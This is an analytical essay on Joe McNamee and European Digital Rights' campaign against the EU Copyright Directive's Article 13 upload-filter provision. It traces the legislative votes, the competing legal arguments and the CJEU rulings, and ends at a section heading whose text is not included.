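# Joe McNamee's opposition to upload filters in the EU Copyright Directive

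## The 2016 proposal, the campaign against it and the 2019 vote

Joe McNamee headed the Brussels office of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital civil rights groups, from 2009 until late 2018. In his last two years there, he and EDRi campaigned against Article 13 of a copyright directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2016. Under Article 13, platforms hosting large amounts of user-uploaded material were to work with copyright owners to keep unlicensed works off their services. EDRi expected platforms to do this with upload filters, software that compares each upload with a database of reference files and can block a match before publication. EDRi called this software a "censorship machine" and wanted the article deleted. The EU adopted an amended version in April 2019 as Article 17 of Directive 2019/790.

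### Liability and matching software before the reform

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 already had rules for illegal uploads. Under Article 14, a host is not liable for material it stores for a user as long as it does not actually know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must remove the material or disable access "expeditiously", or it loses this protection. It also loses its protection against damages claims if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. So if somebody posts a pirated film to a video site, the studio generally cannot claim damages from the site until the site has learned of the film and left it up. Sites usually learn through a notice from the rightsholder, the person or company that owns or manages the copyright.

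Article 15 of the same directive forbids member states from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. The ban covers only general obligations, so courts and authorities can still order a host to end or prevent an infringement. The article also does not stop a company from choosing to scan every upload.

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, is the one that most people on both sides had in mind when they argued about filters. YouTube admits copyright owners to it only if they hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that users upload frequently. These owners supply a reference copy of each work. According to YouTube's *What is a reference?*, the system makes a digital fingerprint from that copy and compares it with the videos that other people upload. YouTube's *How Content ID works* explains that the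 scan runs automatically at upload and that a match produces a claim on the video. The owner chooses beforehand whether a claim will block the video, run advertising on it, or only track it.

The software does not check whether a use is lawful. A match is evidence only that a video contains part of a protected work. The uploader may not have needed permission, because copyright law has exceptions for uses such as quotation, criticism and parody. A clip in a hostile film review can produce the same match as a clip in a bootleg.

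### What Article 13 asked of platforms

The European Commission published its draft directive on 14 September 2016. In the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede a directive's articles), the Commission wrote that services built on user uploads had become main sources of access to content online, and that this affected rightsholders' ability to control the use of their works and to get paid for it. The music industry called its version of this complaint the "value gap", meaning the difference between what upload platforms pay for music and what the industry thinks they should pay.

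The Commission's proposal would require services that store "large amounts" of works uploaded by users, and give the public access to them, to take measures in cooperation with rightsholders. Where a platform had a licence, the measures were to make the licensing agreement function. Otherwise, they were to prevent the availability of works that rightsholders had identified. The measures had to be appropriate and proportionate, and the one example the Commission gave was "effective content recognition technologies". Platforms would also have to tell rightsholders how the technology worked and, when relevant, report on what it found. The platforms themselves would run a complaints and redress mechanism for users.

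The draft did not quantify "large amounts", and the article did not exempt small or non-commercial services. The duty to prevent availability applied to works that a rightsholder had identified, without reference to whether a particular upload was illegal. The article did not mention the copyright exceptions.

One of the recitals went further than the article. The Commission wrote that a service must get licences if it goes beyond providing "physical facilities" and communicates users' uploads to the public, unless it qualifies for the hosting exemption. Whether it qualifies depends on whether it plays an active role, for instance by optimising how uploads appear or by promoting them. Probably every large platform does at least one of these. Even a service that kept the exemption would have to take the protective measures.

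### McNamee before the copyright fight

McNamee had worked on the industry side of internet policy before he set up EDRi's office in 2009. He told Rand (2018), in *An Interview with Joe McNamee Executive Director of EDRi*, that he began on a CompuServe help desk in Britain in 1995, moved to Brussels about two years later, and then worked for 11 or 12 years in a lobbying firm for the European association of internet service providers.

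His first big campaign there was against internet blocking. In 2010 the Commission proposed that member states block access to websites carrying images of child abuse. In an interview with Beckedahl, *Background on the Censilia-plans*, McNamee objected that blocking left the material online and the criminals unprosecuted, that crude blocking would give way to more invasive techniques, and that Europe would lose its standing to criticise Iran and China. He also predicted what he called mission creep, and thought it "absolutely inconceivable" that blocking, once governments had accepted it for child abuse, would not spread to gambling and intellectual property. Parliament rejected mandatory blocking in June 2011. EDRi (2018) counted this among its victories, along with the defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) after street protests in more than 200 European cities.

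The other strand of his work concerned what he called privatised enforcement. EDRi credited him as the researcher and author of a 2011 study, *The slide from "self-regulation" to corporate censorship*, which he summarised in EDRi (2011). He wrote that governments used the term "self-regulation" when they pushed internet companies to monitor, judge and punish their own users, a role the companies mostly had not asked for. He made the same case in 2018, when he told Rand that governments used companies' terms of service to restrict content in ways that the governments legally could not. Having held this view since at least 2011, he was unlikely to welcome Article 13.

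McNamee left the post of EDRi director before the campaign ended. EDRi (2018) announced in March 2018 that he planned to step down at the end of the year, having said when he joined that he would stay for ten years. *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (EDRi, 2018) and *EDRi's leadership transition* (Fernandez, 2024) both give 19 November as the date Fernandez, his successor, would start. The American privacy group EPIC described him as EDRi's former Executive Director when it gave him an award in January 2019 (*The 2019 International Privacy Champion Awardees*, 2019). EDRi's statements on the final deal and the final vote therefore quote Diego Naranjo, its senior policy advisor. Many of its earlier texts are bylined only "By EDRi", so they are good evidence of the organisation's position under McNamee but weaker evidence of his own words.

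### From the first press release to the leaked Council papers

"It could not conceivably be worse," McNamee said on the day of the proposal in EDRi's *New copyright directive fails at every level* (2016), calling the text poison for free speech, European business and creativity. Seven weeks later, EDRi and COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, published a guide to the whole reform that they had prepared together, according to COMMUNIA's *The Copyright Reform* (2016). A chapter in EDRi's *The Copyright Reform* is titled "Mandatory upload filters create a censorship machine", so the slogan was in use by November 2016. EDRi's *EU Copyright Directive* (2016), an unsigned analysis published on 10 November, made the point about "identified" works and set out the objections that the organisation would repeat for the next two years.

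In EDRi's *Back to the Future* (2022), Naranjo wrote that EDRi, COMMUNIA and the coalition Copyright for Creativity were the first to warn about Article 13, while most copyright experts were looking at the new right for press publishers in Article 11. This is a campaigner's account of his own campaign, though academics took up the issue soon afterwards. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow whose researchers also opposed Article 13, lists a February 2017 open letter from European research centres on both articles.

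Parliament's handling of the proposal changed in the summer of 2017. The Legal Affairs Committee led the work on it, and its first rapporteur (the member who steers a bill through Parliament), Therese Comodini Cachia, had produced a draft in March that the academics thought balanced. She left in June for the Maltese parliament, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, took over and became the directive's chief defender.

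On 16 October 2017 EDRi and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) published an open letter asking EU leaders to delete Article 13. The two groups had initiated the letter, according to Liberties' *Article 13 Open letter*, and the full list of 57 signatories included Human Rights Watch, Reporters without Borders and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The signatories were a broader group than the usual copyright reformers, and they argued mainly from fundamental rights and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In EDRi's announcement, *Civil society calls for the deletion of the #censorshipmachine* (2017), McNamee said the proposals would turn the EU from a defender of digital rights into "the leader in dismantling fundamental rights".

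Meanwhile the member states were privately negotiating their own version in the Council, but some papers leaked, and McNamee wrote about two of them. The first, covered in EDRi's *Three EU countries join forces for restrictions & copyright chaos* (2017), was a joint paper from France, Spain and Portugal. It kept the hosting exemption but redefined who could use it. A company that stored users' uploads and was "actively involved" in giving the public access to them would no longer count as a host, which McNamee thought covered practically every hosting service. Larger services would also have to prevent identified works from being available. A user who objected to a block would complain to the platform, which would pass the complaint to the rightsholder who had asked for the block.

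Italy joined the three countries at a Council meeting on 27 April 2018. According to McNamee in EDRi's *The “copyright troika” launches another censorship machine attack* (2018), the four countries now wanted to cover non-profit services too, and to exempt platforms from criminal sanctions and damages if they filtered uploads, took down notified works and kept them down, all by means that rightsholders had agreed to. He called this a "rather hilarious concession". The leaked proposal was a rough version of the arrangement in the final law, which makes platforms directly liable but gives relief to those that take specified steps.

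The Council settled its negotiating position on 25 May 2018. EDRi's *EU Member States agree on monitoring & filtering of internet uploads* (2018) reported that Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Belgium and Hungary voted against it. It also directed readers to saveyourinternet.eu, which EDRi and Copyright for Creativity had set up so that people could email, tweet at and telephone their members of the European Parliament (MEPs).

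### Three votes in 2018

On 20 June 2018, the Legal Affairs Committee backed Voss's text, including Article 13, by what CREATe describes as a narrow margin, and gave him a mandate to open negotiations with the Council. McNamee wondered in EDRi's *MEPs ignore expert advice and vote for mass internet censorship* (2018) whether parliamentarians would publicly support "such an awful proposal, just weeks before the 2019 elections".

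A committee's mandate normally passes with little dispute, but Parliament's rules let a tenth of its members, then 76, force a vote of the full house, and enough of them objected by the deadline. On 5 July the plenary rejected the mandate by 318 votes to 278, with 31 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament to review copyright rules in September* (2018). Just before the vote, Catherine Stihler, who had handled Article 13 for the Internal Market Committee, asked her colleagues to reject it. She cited the misgivings of the UN's free expression rapporteur and of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and a petition with almost a million signatures that she had received the day before.

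The directive remained under consideration, but all 751 MEPs could now propose amendments in September, including one to delete Article 13, as EDRi pointed out in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *European Union rejects controversial copyright reforms*. The same article reports that CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, was disappointed. Voss said he regretted the result and would try to address people's concerns.

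On 12 September Parliament adopted a position by 438 votes to 226, with 39 abstentions. Article 13 passed in a separate vote, 366 to 297, with amendments from Voss that, in CREATe's reading, left most of the original language in place. Naranjo, speaking for EDRi in its *EU Parliament flip-flops backwards on copyright* (2018), expected the coming negotiation between Parliament and Council to produce "a cocktail of both poisons".

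### Bots, Google and the street

Before the July vote, Voss told the plenary that Google and Facebook were behind the opposition campaign, which he said was "based on lies". Rieck (2018) makes this charge most fully in *Dismal Turnout For Anti-Copyright Directive Protests in EU Suggests Little Real Opposition*, a guest post on an American musicians' rights blog.

Volker Rieck traced saveyourinternet.eu to Copyright for Creativity, which had 42 members, including EDRi. He reported that its money came mainly from George Soros's Open Society Foundation and an American trade association to which Google, Facebook and Amazon belong, and that the lobbying group running its secretariat also worked for Google. Several MEPs told him they had received between 50,000 and 70,000 emails. He calculated from one campaign-tool supplier's price list that sending that many could have cost as little as $549.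 Opponents had called 27 demonstrations across Europe for the last weekend of August 2018. Rieck had attendance estimates for 15 of them, which totalled 447 people, including 100 in Berlin and six in Łódź.

Some of these claims hold up. Naranjo confirms that EDRi launched the site with Copyright for Creativity, and when a website lets one person email many MEPs with a click, the number of emails is a poor guide to the number of people who object. But Rieck conceded that it was "entirely unclear" how far bots, or people outside the EU, had produced the messages. He had shown that someone could fake such a campaign cheaply and that technology companies had put money into a coalition behind this one, but not that the senders were fake.

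The argument that few people had joined street protests lasted about seven months. On the weekend before the final vote in March 2019, 200,000 people demonstrated, according to Felix Reda, the German Pirate MEP who led the opposition in Parliament, and by then the petition against upload filters had five million signatures. Reda was not a neutral source, but his figure is 250 times the maximum of 800 that Rieck had given for all of Europe in August, so even a large exaggeration would leave turnout well above Rieck's number. In his plenary speech, which CREATe transcribed, Reda said colleagues had dismissed constituents' emails as the work of bots and that one had claimed protesters were paid. According to EDRi, the Commission published a blog post calling the campaigners a "mob", then deleted it and said readers had misunderstood, and thousands took to the streets in response.

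As he was leaving EDRi, McNamee told Baker in *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi* that nobody could speak on copyright any more without being accused of being "part of the Google machine". He blamed the technology companies. They had lobbied against the EU's data protection law a few years earlier, much of the time through trade associations and a friendly think tank, and he thought this had damaged trust in anyone who claimed to speak for the public. He added that Google did not oppose the crucial elements of the directive.

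That last remark is hard to reconcile with Voss's account or with Naranjo's, since Naranjo recalls that large and small platforms did raise the alarm about direct liability and the duty to negotiate with rightsholders. Perhaps McNamee meant the filtering, which YouTube was already doing. If so, Google and EDRi both opposed the text but for different reasons, and a shared funder for one campaign site does not establish whose objections brought people into the street.

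### The final vote

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on the night of 13 February 2019. Naranjo called it "the worst version of the 'censorship machine' we've seen so far" in a statement that EUbusiness reprinted as *Copyright Directive* (2019). In March EDRi paid for 17 activists to travel to Brussels and Strasbourg to lobby MEPs.

On 26 March, before voting on the directive, Parliament voted on whether to allow amendments to the text. That motion failed by five votes, EDRi reported in a statement that EUbusiness reprinted as *Censorship machine takes over EU's internet* (2019), so members never voted on the amendments to delete Article 13. Parliament then passed the whole directive by 348 votes to 274. Several MEPs later corrected their recorded votes on the motion, saying they had meant to vote the other way. Parliament enters such corrections in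 its minutes, but they do not change a result.

A rough calculation suggests that deletion would have passed. By EDRi's count, 55 MEPs who had supported the article in September now wanted it deleted. If those 55 had switched sides in the September vote, which the article won by 366 to 297, deletion would have won by 352 to 311. This assumes that the same members voted and that nobody switched in the other direction. It suggests that the campaign came much closer to succeeding on the procedural motion than the final tally indicates.

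The Council approved the directive by qualified majority on 15 April 2019. CREATe lists Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Sweden as voting against, with Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstaining. Italy had been asking for a stricter text a year earlier. Germany, which had voted against the Council's position in May 2018, now voted in favour. Reda told the plenary that a German newspaper had uncovered a deal with France involving the Nord Stream gas pipeline. The German government attached a declaration to its vote, saying it would aim to put the new Article 17 into national law without upload filters and to apply it only to dominant platforms.

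## The arguments of McNamee and EDRi, and the supporters' case

### The value gap

Supporters of Article 13 thought the law gave upload platforms too strong a bargaining position, which let them get music and film too cheaply. The European Commission warned in the opening memorandum of its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) that rightsholders' trouble getting paid could endanger European creative production.

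The music industry made the point by comparing YouTube with Spotify. Spotify chooses its own catalogue, so it needs a licence before it can play a song, and a label that dislikes the price can keep its songs off the service. If a label refuses YouTube's terms, users upload its songs anyway, and YouTube keeps the hosting exemption as long as it removes each copy the label reports, so the label can either accept the offer or keep sending notices. Annemarie Bridy, an American law professor who was sceptical of filtering laws, explained on the law blog Balkinization in 2019 that the labels had negotiated under these conditions and considered their share of the advertising revenue unfair. She also thought the industry wanted a bigger share and did not really want infringing uploads removed from YouTube, a market that had brought it more than six billion dollars.

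Voss (2018), in *A new definition of platform liability is necessary to protect European works*, called the hosting exemption "an invitation to misuse" and argued that whoever profits from infringing uploads should be liable for them. A platform that is liable from the moment of upload needs a licence, so a label can hurt it by refusing to grant one. The same reasoning appears in the European Parliament's *Questions and Answers on issues about the digital copyright directive*. Voss also worried about less popular works. Labels, publishers and film producers fund these with income from their hits, and he expected them to stop if platforms kept distributing everything without paying fairly.

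This is a plausible account of the bargaining, but the rightsholder is often a company rather than the artist. The Commission acknowledged in its memorandum that authors and performers often have a weak bargaining position when they license their rights, and proposed separate measures to address this. Musicians' contracts would determine how much of any larger payment from YouTube reached them.

Supporters pointed out that the big platforms already used filters. Parliament's press service conceded that complaints about the removal of legitimate material "may at times be valid", but said that people should direct them at the companies that design the filters. Users could also complain to the platform and have a mistake corrected. The press service added that the directive created no new obligations for platforms, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same document that the directive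 would increase their legal liability.

Voss described some of his opponents as "digital do-gooders" who wanted free access to everything and would tolerate no monitoring. EDRi's position was narrower. The open letter of October 2017 objected to making platforms look for infringing material themselves, but not to their existing duty to remove it after a notice.

### What McNamee said himself

McNamee's quotes in the press from October 2017 and June 2018 condemn the proposal but contain little argument. His reasoning is easier to find in a signed essay from 2013 and in an article he wrote with Naranjo in October 2017.

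CircleID's *Civil Society Groups Call for Deletion of Internet Filtering Provision in EU Copyright Proposal* credits McNamee with saying that a filter would have to monitor all uploads and could not tell infringements from legal uses. In EDRi's press release, those sentences are outside the quotation marks, so he may never have said them.

### A match is not an infringement

EDRi's most basic objection was that matching software cannot recognise a lawful use. In November 2016 it wrote that platforms would have to block any parody using a work that a rightsholder had identified. That was the most pessimistic reading of the draft, which also required the measures to be proportionate, but the technical problem did not depend on the draft's wording. In *Axel Voss's JURI Report on Article 13 Would Violate Internet Users' Fundamental Rights* (2018), Christina Angelopoulos, a copyright scholar at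 Cambridge, wrote that the technology had improved but still could not identify a parody or decide whether one work criticises another. She added that copyright exceptions differed between member states. Even a filter that understood parody would therefore need a separate version for each country.

Supporters could answer the point about national differences by citing the final directive, which obliges every member state to protect uploads made for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche. The European Parliament said this would make memes safer than before. But making parody legal in all 27 countries does not make software better at recognising it, so a person still has to look at the upload.

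### Why a platform would block too much

A platform may have to pay the rightsholder if it leaves up an infringing video, but it usually pays nothing if it deletes a lawful one. The open letter's signatories therefore expected platforms to filter excessively.

An invented example shows how lopsided a platform's costs can be. Suppose a filter matches a clip that has a 10% chance of infringing copyright. Leaving up an infringing clip costs the platform €500 in damages and legal fees, while blocking a lawful one costs it five cents in lost advertising. The platform can also pay a person €2 to check the clip, and the person is always right.

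| What the platform does | Expected cost | Expected cost if each wrongful block also cost €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the clip up | €50.00 | €50.00 |
| Blocks it | about €0.05 | about €18.05 |
| Pays a person to check | €2.00 | €2.00 |

Without a penalty for wrongful blocking, the platform does best by blocking a clip that is 90% likely to be lawful rather than paying even €2 to check it. With the penalty, checking is the cheapest option. Real platforms also lose users if they block too much, which the example leaves out.

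McNamee had made a version of this argument for years. In *Getting copyright right* (2013), he recalled that publishers and the music industry campaigned in 1999 and 2000 against a copyright exception for the temporary copies that networks make. Without that exception, internet companies would have needed permission to operate. He thought they would have had to monitor and censor their customers however the publishers wanted, and he warned that new liability could still turn them into "a privatised police force".

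Supporters replied that platforms would buy licences, and that a platform with a licence for a song has no reason to block a clip that uses it. Angelopoulos, following the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, considered this practically impossible, because a platform would need a licence from every copyright holder in the EU. She was right about complete coverage, though deals with the largest music companies would probably cover many matches on a site full of music. They would not help with a film that the studio refuses to license.

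Even before the reform, hosts had some incentive to over-block, because a host that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability. Article 13 would extend that incentive from reported files to every uploaded file.

### Pressure without an order

The Commission's draft did not require anyone to install a filter. McNamee and Naranjo thought this was deliberate. In EDRi's *EU Council legal services unclear about censorship filters* (2017), they wrote that the provision was "designed to coerce the companies into imposing the measure".

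McNamee and Naranjo considered it a legal defect, as well as a political trick, to threaten companies with liability instead of ordering them to filter. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction on a right such as free expression must be "provided for by law", be necessary, and serve a genuine public interest. If a law orders a filter, people can read what it covers and a court can test it. But the threat of liability leaves companies to work out a response, so the rules that decide whether a video appears are in their software settings and terms of service. McNamee and Naranjo did not believe that such rules could be as clear and predictable as the Court of Justice demands.

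David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression (2018), raised the same concern under international human rights law. By June 2018 the member states' version required "best efforts" and "effective and proportionate measures", and he thought such vague terms would lead companies to err on the side of caution.

The European Commission's *Reply to Open Letter* (2018), addressed to McNamee and signed by Marco Giorello, a head of unit, said that platforms were "not under an obligation to apply specific measures of monitoring". Parliament's press service likewise said there was no requirement for upload filters, but conceded that large platforms "may end up opting for filters" if they came up with nothing better.

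Few people outside the institutions expected them to find a better option than filtering, and some governments also doubted that they would. In their *Written questions* (2017), six member states, including Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands, told the Council's lawyers that platforms could meet the duty only with identification and filtering technology. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2019) drew the same conclusion from the final text, which requires platforms to have permission for the works on their sites and makes them liable if they don't.

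Agence Europe's *Copyright* reported in September 2018 that Voss had removed a reference to "technical measures" from the text to win over other MEPs. The change did little to address EDRi's objection, because platforms would still be liable and it is even harder to argue that a restriction is provided for by law when the law does not mention it.

### Complaints and chilling effects

The supporters' main safeguard against mistakes was the right to complain, which EDRi thought would be worth very little. EDRi wrote in 2016 that platforms almost always remove material under their own terms of service rather than copyright law. A right to contest copyright decisions does not help a user whose video was officially removed for breaking those terms. McNamee and Naranjo called removal under the terms of service "the cheap and easy option". Kaye agreed that platforms had no incentive to say they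 were acting under the directive, and that relying on their terms was legally safer for them. EDRi's unsigned post *Killing parody, killing memes, killing the internet?* (2017) compared the right to complain with the right to shout at clouds.

Krzysztof Siewicz of the Modern Poland Foundation, an EDRi member, argued in EDRi's *Commission claims that general monitoring is not general monitoring* (2018) that a user would struggle to build a court case about something the platform had never published. National copyright laws also tended to treat parody and quotation as defences against the rightsholder, and rarely gave users a right they could enforce against a platform.

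Angelopoulos also criticized the complaint procedure in the text that the Legal Affairs Committee had just approved. Rightsholders would have to justify a block only after a user complained, and one recital suggested that they would assess the complaint too, so a studio could end up judging its own dispute with a user. She thought a complaint would usually come too late for a meme in a discussion forum, because the conversation would have moved on.

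The Commission thought the complaint mechanism helped make its proposal balanced. This is true only if platforms admit that a block is about copyright, someone reviews it promptly, and users bother to complain. EDRi doubted that all three conditions would be met, but nobody could check its prediction before the law was in force.

The claim about chilling effects was more speculative. Angelopoulos expected people to speak less freely once platforms compared everything they posted with a database and they had to fight for each lawful use of somebody else's work. This is plausible, since someone who expects a video to be blocked may not bother to make it. Parliament's press service replied that whatever was legal to share would remain so. This is true but does not answer the objection, which was about people's willingness to share lawful material.

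### Who could afford a filter

EDRi predicted in 2017 that only the current internet giants would survive Article 13, and that the global internet would become "Googlebook". According to Bridy, Google said in 2018 that it had invested $100 million in building and running Content ID. Smaller companies would have to buy a filter from another company, and the two sides disagreed about the price.

The Commission's impact assessment estimated that a small service with few transactions could get a filter from €900 a month. CopyBuzz, a website critical of the reform, countered with a 2017 study which found that medium-sized file-hosting companies paid between $10,000 and $25,000 a month in licence fees alone for Audible Magic, a commercial filter. The figures are compatible because they describe customers of different sizes, but a small service that grows will move from the first price towards the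 second. Angelopoulos added that vendors rarely publish their prices and that cheap filters make more mistakes, so those mistakes could affect users of small platforms most.

Voss considered the argument about start-ups "legally invalid" and wrote that a small, innovative restaurant must follow the hygiene rules like any other. Parliament nevertheless included an exception for micro and small businesses in its position of September 2018. In the final deal, lighter duties apply to platforms that are less than three years old, turn over less than €10 million a year and have fewer than 5 million monthly visitors. A platform must meet all three conditions, so a small forum loses this relief after three years even if it has not grown. The claim that "only the giants will survive" was still an exaggeration, because the directive covers only platforms whose main purpose is to store, organise and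 promote large amounts of copyrighted uploads for profit. According to Parliament's press service, this excludes Wikipedia, GitHub and eBay.

### Scarlet Extended and Netlog

Two rulings of the Court of Justice supported EDRi's position. Both came from attempts by SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers, authors and publishers, to make an internet company install a filter. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the company was an internet access provider. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court found that the filter would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct a business, would analyse all its customers' traffic, and might block lawful communications.

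The second company, Netlog, was a social network, so its case is much closer to Article 13. SABAM asked Netlog for a fee in 2009 and then took it to court in Brussels, seeking €1,000 for each day that Netlog continued to make SABAM's works available without permission. The Brussels court asked the Court of Justice whether it could order a host to install a preventive filter, entirely at the host's expense, that covered all users indiscriminately for an unlimited period.

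In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the CJEU ruled that a court could not order the social network Netlog to filter everything its users stored for copyright infringement. Netlog would have had to find the files likely to contain protected works, decide which were unlawful and block those. That would have meant watching almost everything all its users stored, which is the general monitoring that Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive forbids. The Court also held that such an order would not strike a fair balance between copyright and the host's freedom to conduct a business, the users' right to protection of their personal data, and their freedom to receive and impart information. It found that the filter could undermine this last freedom because it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content.

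The open letter's signatories concluded that the Court of Justice would "almost certainly" reject a law that required filtering. They expected national constitutional courts to be tempted to disapply such a law and the Court of Justice to annul it. They cited the Data Retention Directive as a precedent, which the Court struck down in 2014 for violating the Charter.

That precedent shows the Court is willing to annul a directive, but the comparison is inexact. The Data Retention Directive required companies to store communications data, whereas Article 13 let platforms choose their measures. *Netlog* also concerned one particular order, which had no cost-sharing or time limit, and the EU's legislature could try to write a law that differed on those points. The forecast therefore depended on two further claims, that Article 13 required filtering in practice and that no safeguards could make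 the filtering acceptable.

### The Council Legal Service opinion

The Council's own lawyers considered these questions in an opinion dated 11 October 2017, which Politico leaked on the day of the open letter. They were answering questions from the six member states and separate questions from Germany. Opponents of Article 13 soon gave incompatible accounts of the opinion. Statewatch (2017), a civil liberties group, said the lawyers had found that Article 13 did "necessarily" imply automated censorship. CopyBuzz's *Council Legal Service on ©* (2017), written by the coordinator of Copyright for Creativity, reported nearly the opposite, that a censorship filter would be illegal and that Article 13 therefore could not require one. McNamee and Naranjo thought the lawyers had deliberately avoided saying anything clearly.

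The lawyers' reading seems the best of the three. They noted that *Scarlet Extended* and *Netlog* turned on the "specific and particular circumstances of those cases", which left room for a different filter. They wrote that Article 13 did not explicitly impose content recognition, that measures must not be overly costly or complicated, and that rightsholders should bear part of the cost. In McNamee and Naranjo's summary, the lawyers concluded that the measures were not necessarily disproportionate. The lawyers criticised the recital about the hosting exemption much more strongly, writing that its "confusing terms" raised legitimate questions to which "regrettably, no clear answers are given".

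McNamee and Naranjo mainly complained that the governments had not asked about Article 52(1) of the Charter, so the lawyers never considered whether the restriction was provided for by law. They also mocked the lawyers' view that there was no breach of data protection if the filter processed no personal data. They asked how a user could then complain to a company that did not know whose upload it had blocked. And they pointed out that narrowing the hosting exemption for copyright alone would treat uploading a meme more harshly than uploading a beheading video.

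They made an important mistake in writing that the Court had ruled against filtering in *Telekabel* as well as in *Netlog*. In *Telekabel*, in 2014, the Court allowed an order that required an access provider to block a website but let it choose how, provided that users did not unnecessarily lose access to lawful information. The case concerned one website rather than every upload, but it was a precedent for a law that requires a result without specifying a method. Although they cited it as support, it weakened the argument about coercion.

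### General or specific monitoring

The Commission's reply to the open letter arrived on 1 February 2018, three and a half months late. Giorello wrote that Article 13 was a "sector-specific obligation" that struck a fair balance and did not entail general monitoring, partly because rightsholders would have to help identify the works. Siewicz had already found a fuller version of this argument in the Commission's guidance on enforcing intellectual property. The E-Commerce Directive allows monitoring "in a specific case", and the Commission inferred that hosts could be required to stop uploads of particular works that rightsholders had named.

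Siewicz replied that specific monitoring in this sense "means searching everything, looking for millions of 'specific cases'". Anne-Morgane Devriendt, an EDRi intern, made the same point in EDRi's *Smashing the law without breaking it* (2018) and compared the Commission's reasoning with that of the US National Security Agency.

The Commission and EDRi disagreed about what made monitoring general. The Commission considered it specific if the software looked for particular works, while EDRi considered it general if the software looked through everybody's files. Angelopoulos, who sided with EDRi, acknowledged that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a view like the Commission's, although the German court at least required a court order first. She countered with decisions from France's highest civil court and the EU's Court of Justice, which in *McFadden* had described general monitoring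 as monitoring all the information that a provider transmits.

The *Netlog* ruling also supports EDRi on this point. SABAM wanted a filter only for works in which it claimed rights, but the Court still called the monitoring general because of how many files and users it would affect. The Commission could answer that the order SABAM sought also covered works that did not exist yet, and that Netlog alone would have had to identify the works.

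Even if EDRi was right about the word "general", its argument from Article 15 was weaker than the open letter's argument from free expression. Article 15 protects services covered by the E-Commerce Directive's liability exemptions, and it was unclear whether a platform that had lost the hosting exemption still counted. Giorello's letter says that Article 13 involves no general monitoring as the E-Commerce Directive defines it "(where applicable)", which left that question open. The EU can also amend one directive with another, but no directive can override the Charter, on which the free expression argument relied. Angelopoulos conceded that help from rightsholders might make the burden on platforms acceptable, but that help would not enable the software to recognise a parody.

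## Whether Article 17 requires filters, and whether EU law allows them

Parliament and the member states rewrote much of Article 13 before it became law. The adopted version, Article 17, makes platforms directly liable for their users' uploads, which the Commission's draft article had not done. It also gives users protections that the Commission had left out. Poland then asked the Court of Justice to decide whether those protections were enough.

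### What platforms have to do

Under Article 17(1), a platform that gives the public access to users' uploads is itself communicating those works to the public, so it needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 17(3) removes the hosting exemption for these uploads. The Commission's draft had only a milder version of this, in a recital.

A platform cannot license everything, if only because rightsholders are free to refuse. Paragraph 4 therefore lets it escape liability for an unlicensed upload if it can show that it did all of the following:

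- It made best efforts to get permission.
- It made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep specific works off the service once rightsholders had supplied the "relevant and necessary information" about them.
- It removed works promptly after a properly substantiated notice, and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

Paragraph 5 adds that the effort must be proportionate. A court has to consider the size and audience of the service, the kind of works people upload, and the cost of suitable tools.

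Paragraph 6 relaxes the rules for small new services, which the 2016 draft did not do. A service under the age and turnover limits only has to seek licences and remove works after a notice. If it averages more than 5 million visitors a month, it also has to stop those works from being uploaded again, but it does not have to look for works that nobody has reported.

### What users gained

The most important addition is paragraph 7, under which cooperation between platforms and rightsholders must not prevent the availability of uploads that do not infringe copyright, including those covered by an exception. It also makes the exceptions for quotation, parody and similar uses mandatory in every member state. Paragraph 8 adds that the article must not lead to any general monitoring obligation. None of these provisions were in the Commission's 2016 version of the article.

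Paragraph 9 is more demanding than the complaints procedure the Commission had proposed. Platforms must handle complaints without undue delay, and a person must review any decision to block or remove an upload. Rightsholders must justify their requests. Users can also take a dispute to court or to an impartial body outside the courts.

*Article 17*, a June 2024 retrospective on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, credits the campaign with these changes, because lawmakers kept adding protections for users to overcome the opposition. But because of these additions, platforms must try hard to keep unlicensed works off their services and must not block lawful uses of the same works. When a filter finds a match, the platform may not know which duty applies.

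### Poland's challenge

Poland sued on 24 May 2019, less than six weeks after the Council approved the directive. It asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul the duties in Article 17 to keep works off a service and to stop them from returning or, failing that, to annul the whole article. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court refused to consider the narrower request because it found that, without those duties, Article 17 would be a substantially different law and much more favourable to platforms. It therefore considered only whether to annul the whole article.

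Poland argued, much as EDRi had, that platforms could avoid liability only by filtering every upload, and that the filters would block some lawful uploads. It added that the law gave platforms "carte blanche" in designing the filters, and that people could lose interest in a blocked upload before a complaint succeeded.

Parliament and the Council, supported by Spain, France, Portugal and the Commission, denied that Article 17 restricted free expression. They added that even if it did, the restriction was not attributable to the EU legislature.

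The Court disagreed with them on both points. It held that platforms have to review uploads before publication once rightsholders have supplied the necessary information. Depending on the number of files and the type of work, platforms are "required to use automatic recognition and filtering tools". At the hearing, nobody defending the law could name an alternative to these tools. The Court therefore concluded that the restriction on free expression was a direct consequence of the law.

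This largely settles the argument about coercion in favour of McNamee and Naranjo. The assurances from the Commission and Parliament's press service that the law did not require filters were misleading for large video and music platforms. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* (2022), published eight days after the judgment, recalled the warning that filters could become mandatory on "most online platforms". That warning was too broad, because Article 17 does not apply to every website and a service with few uploads might still manage without a filter.

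### Why the Court upheld the article

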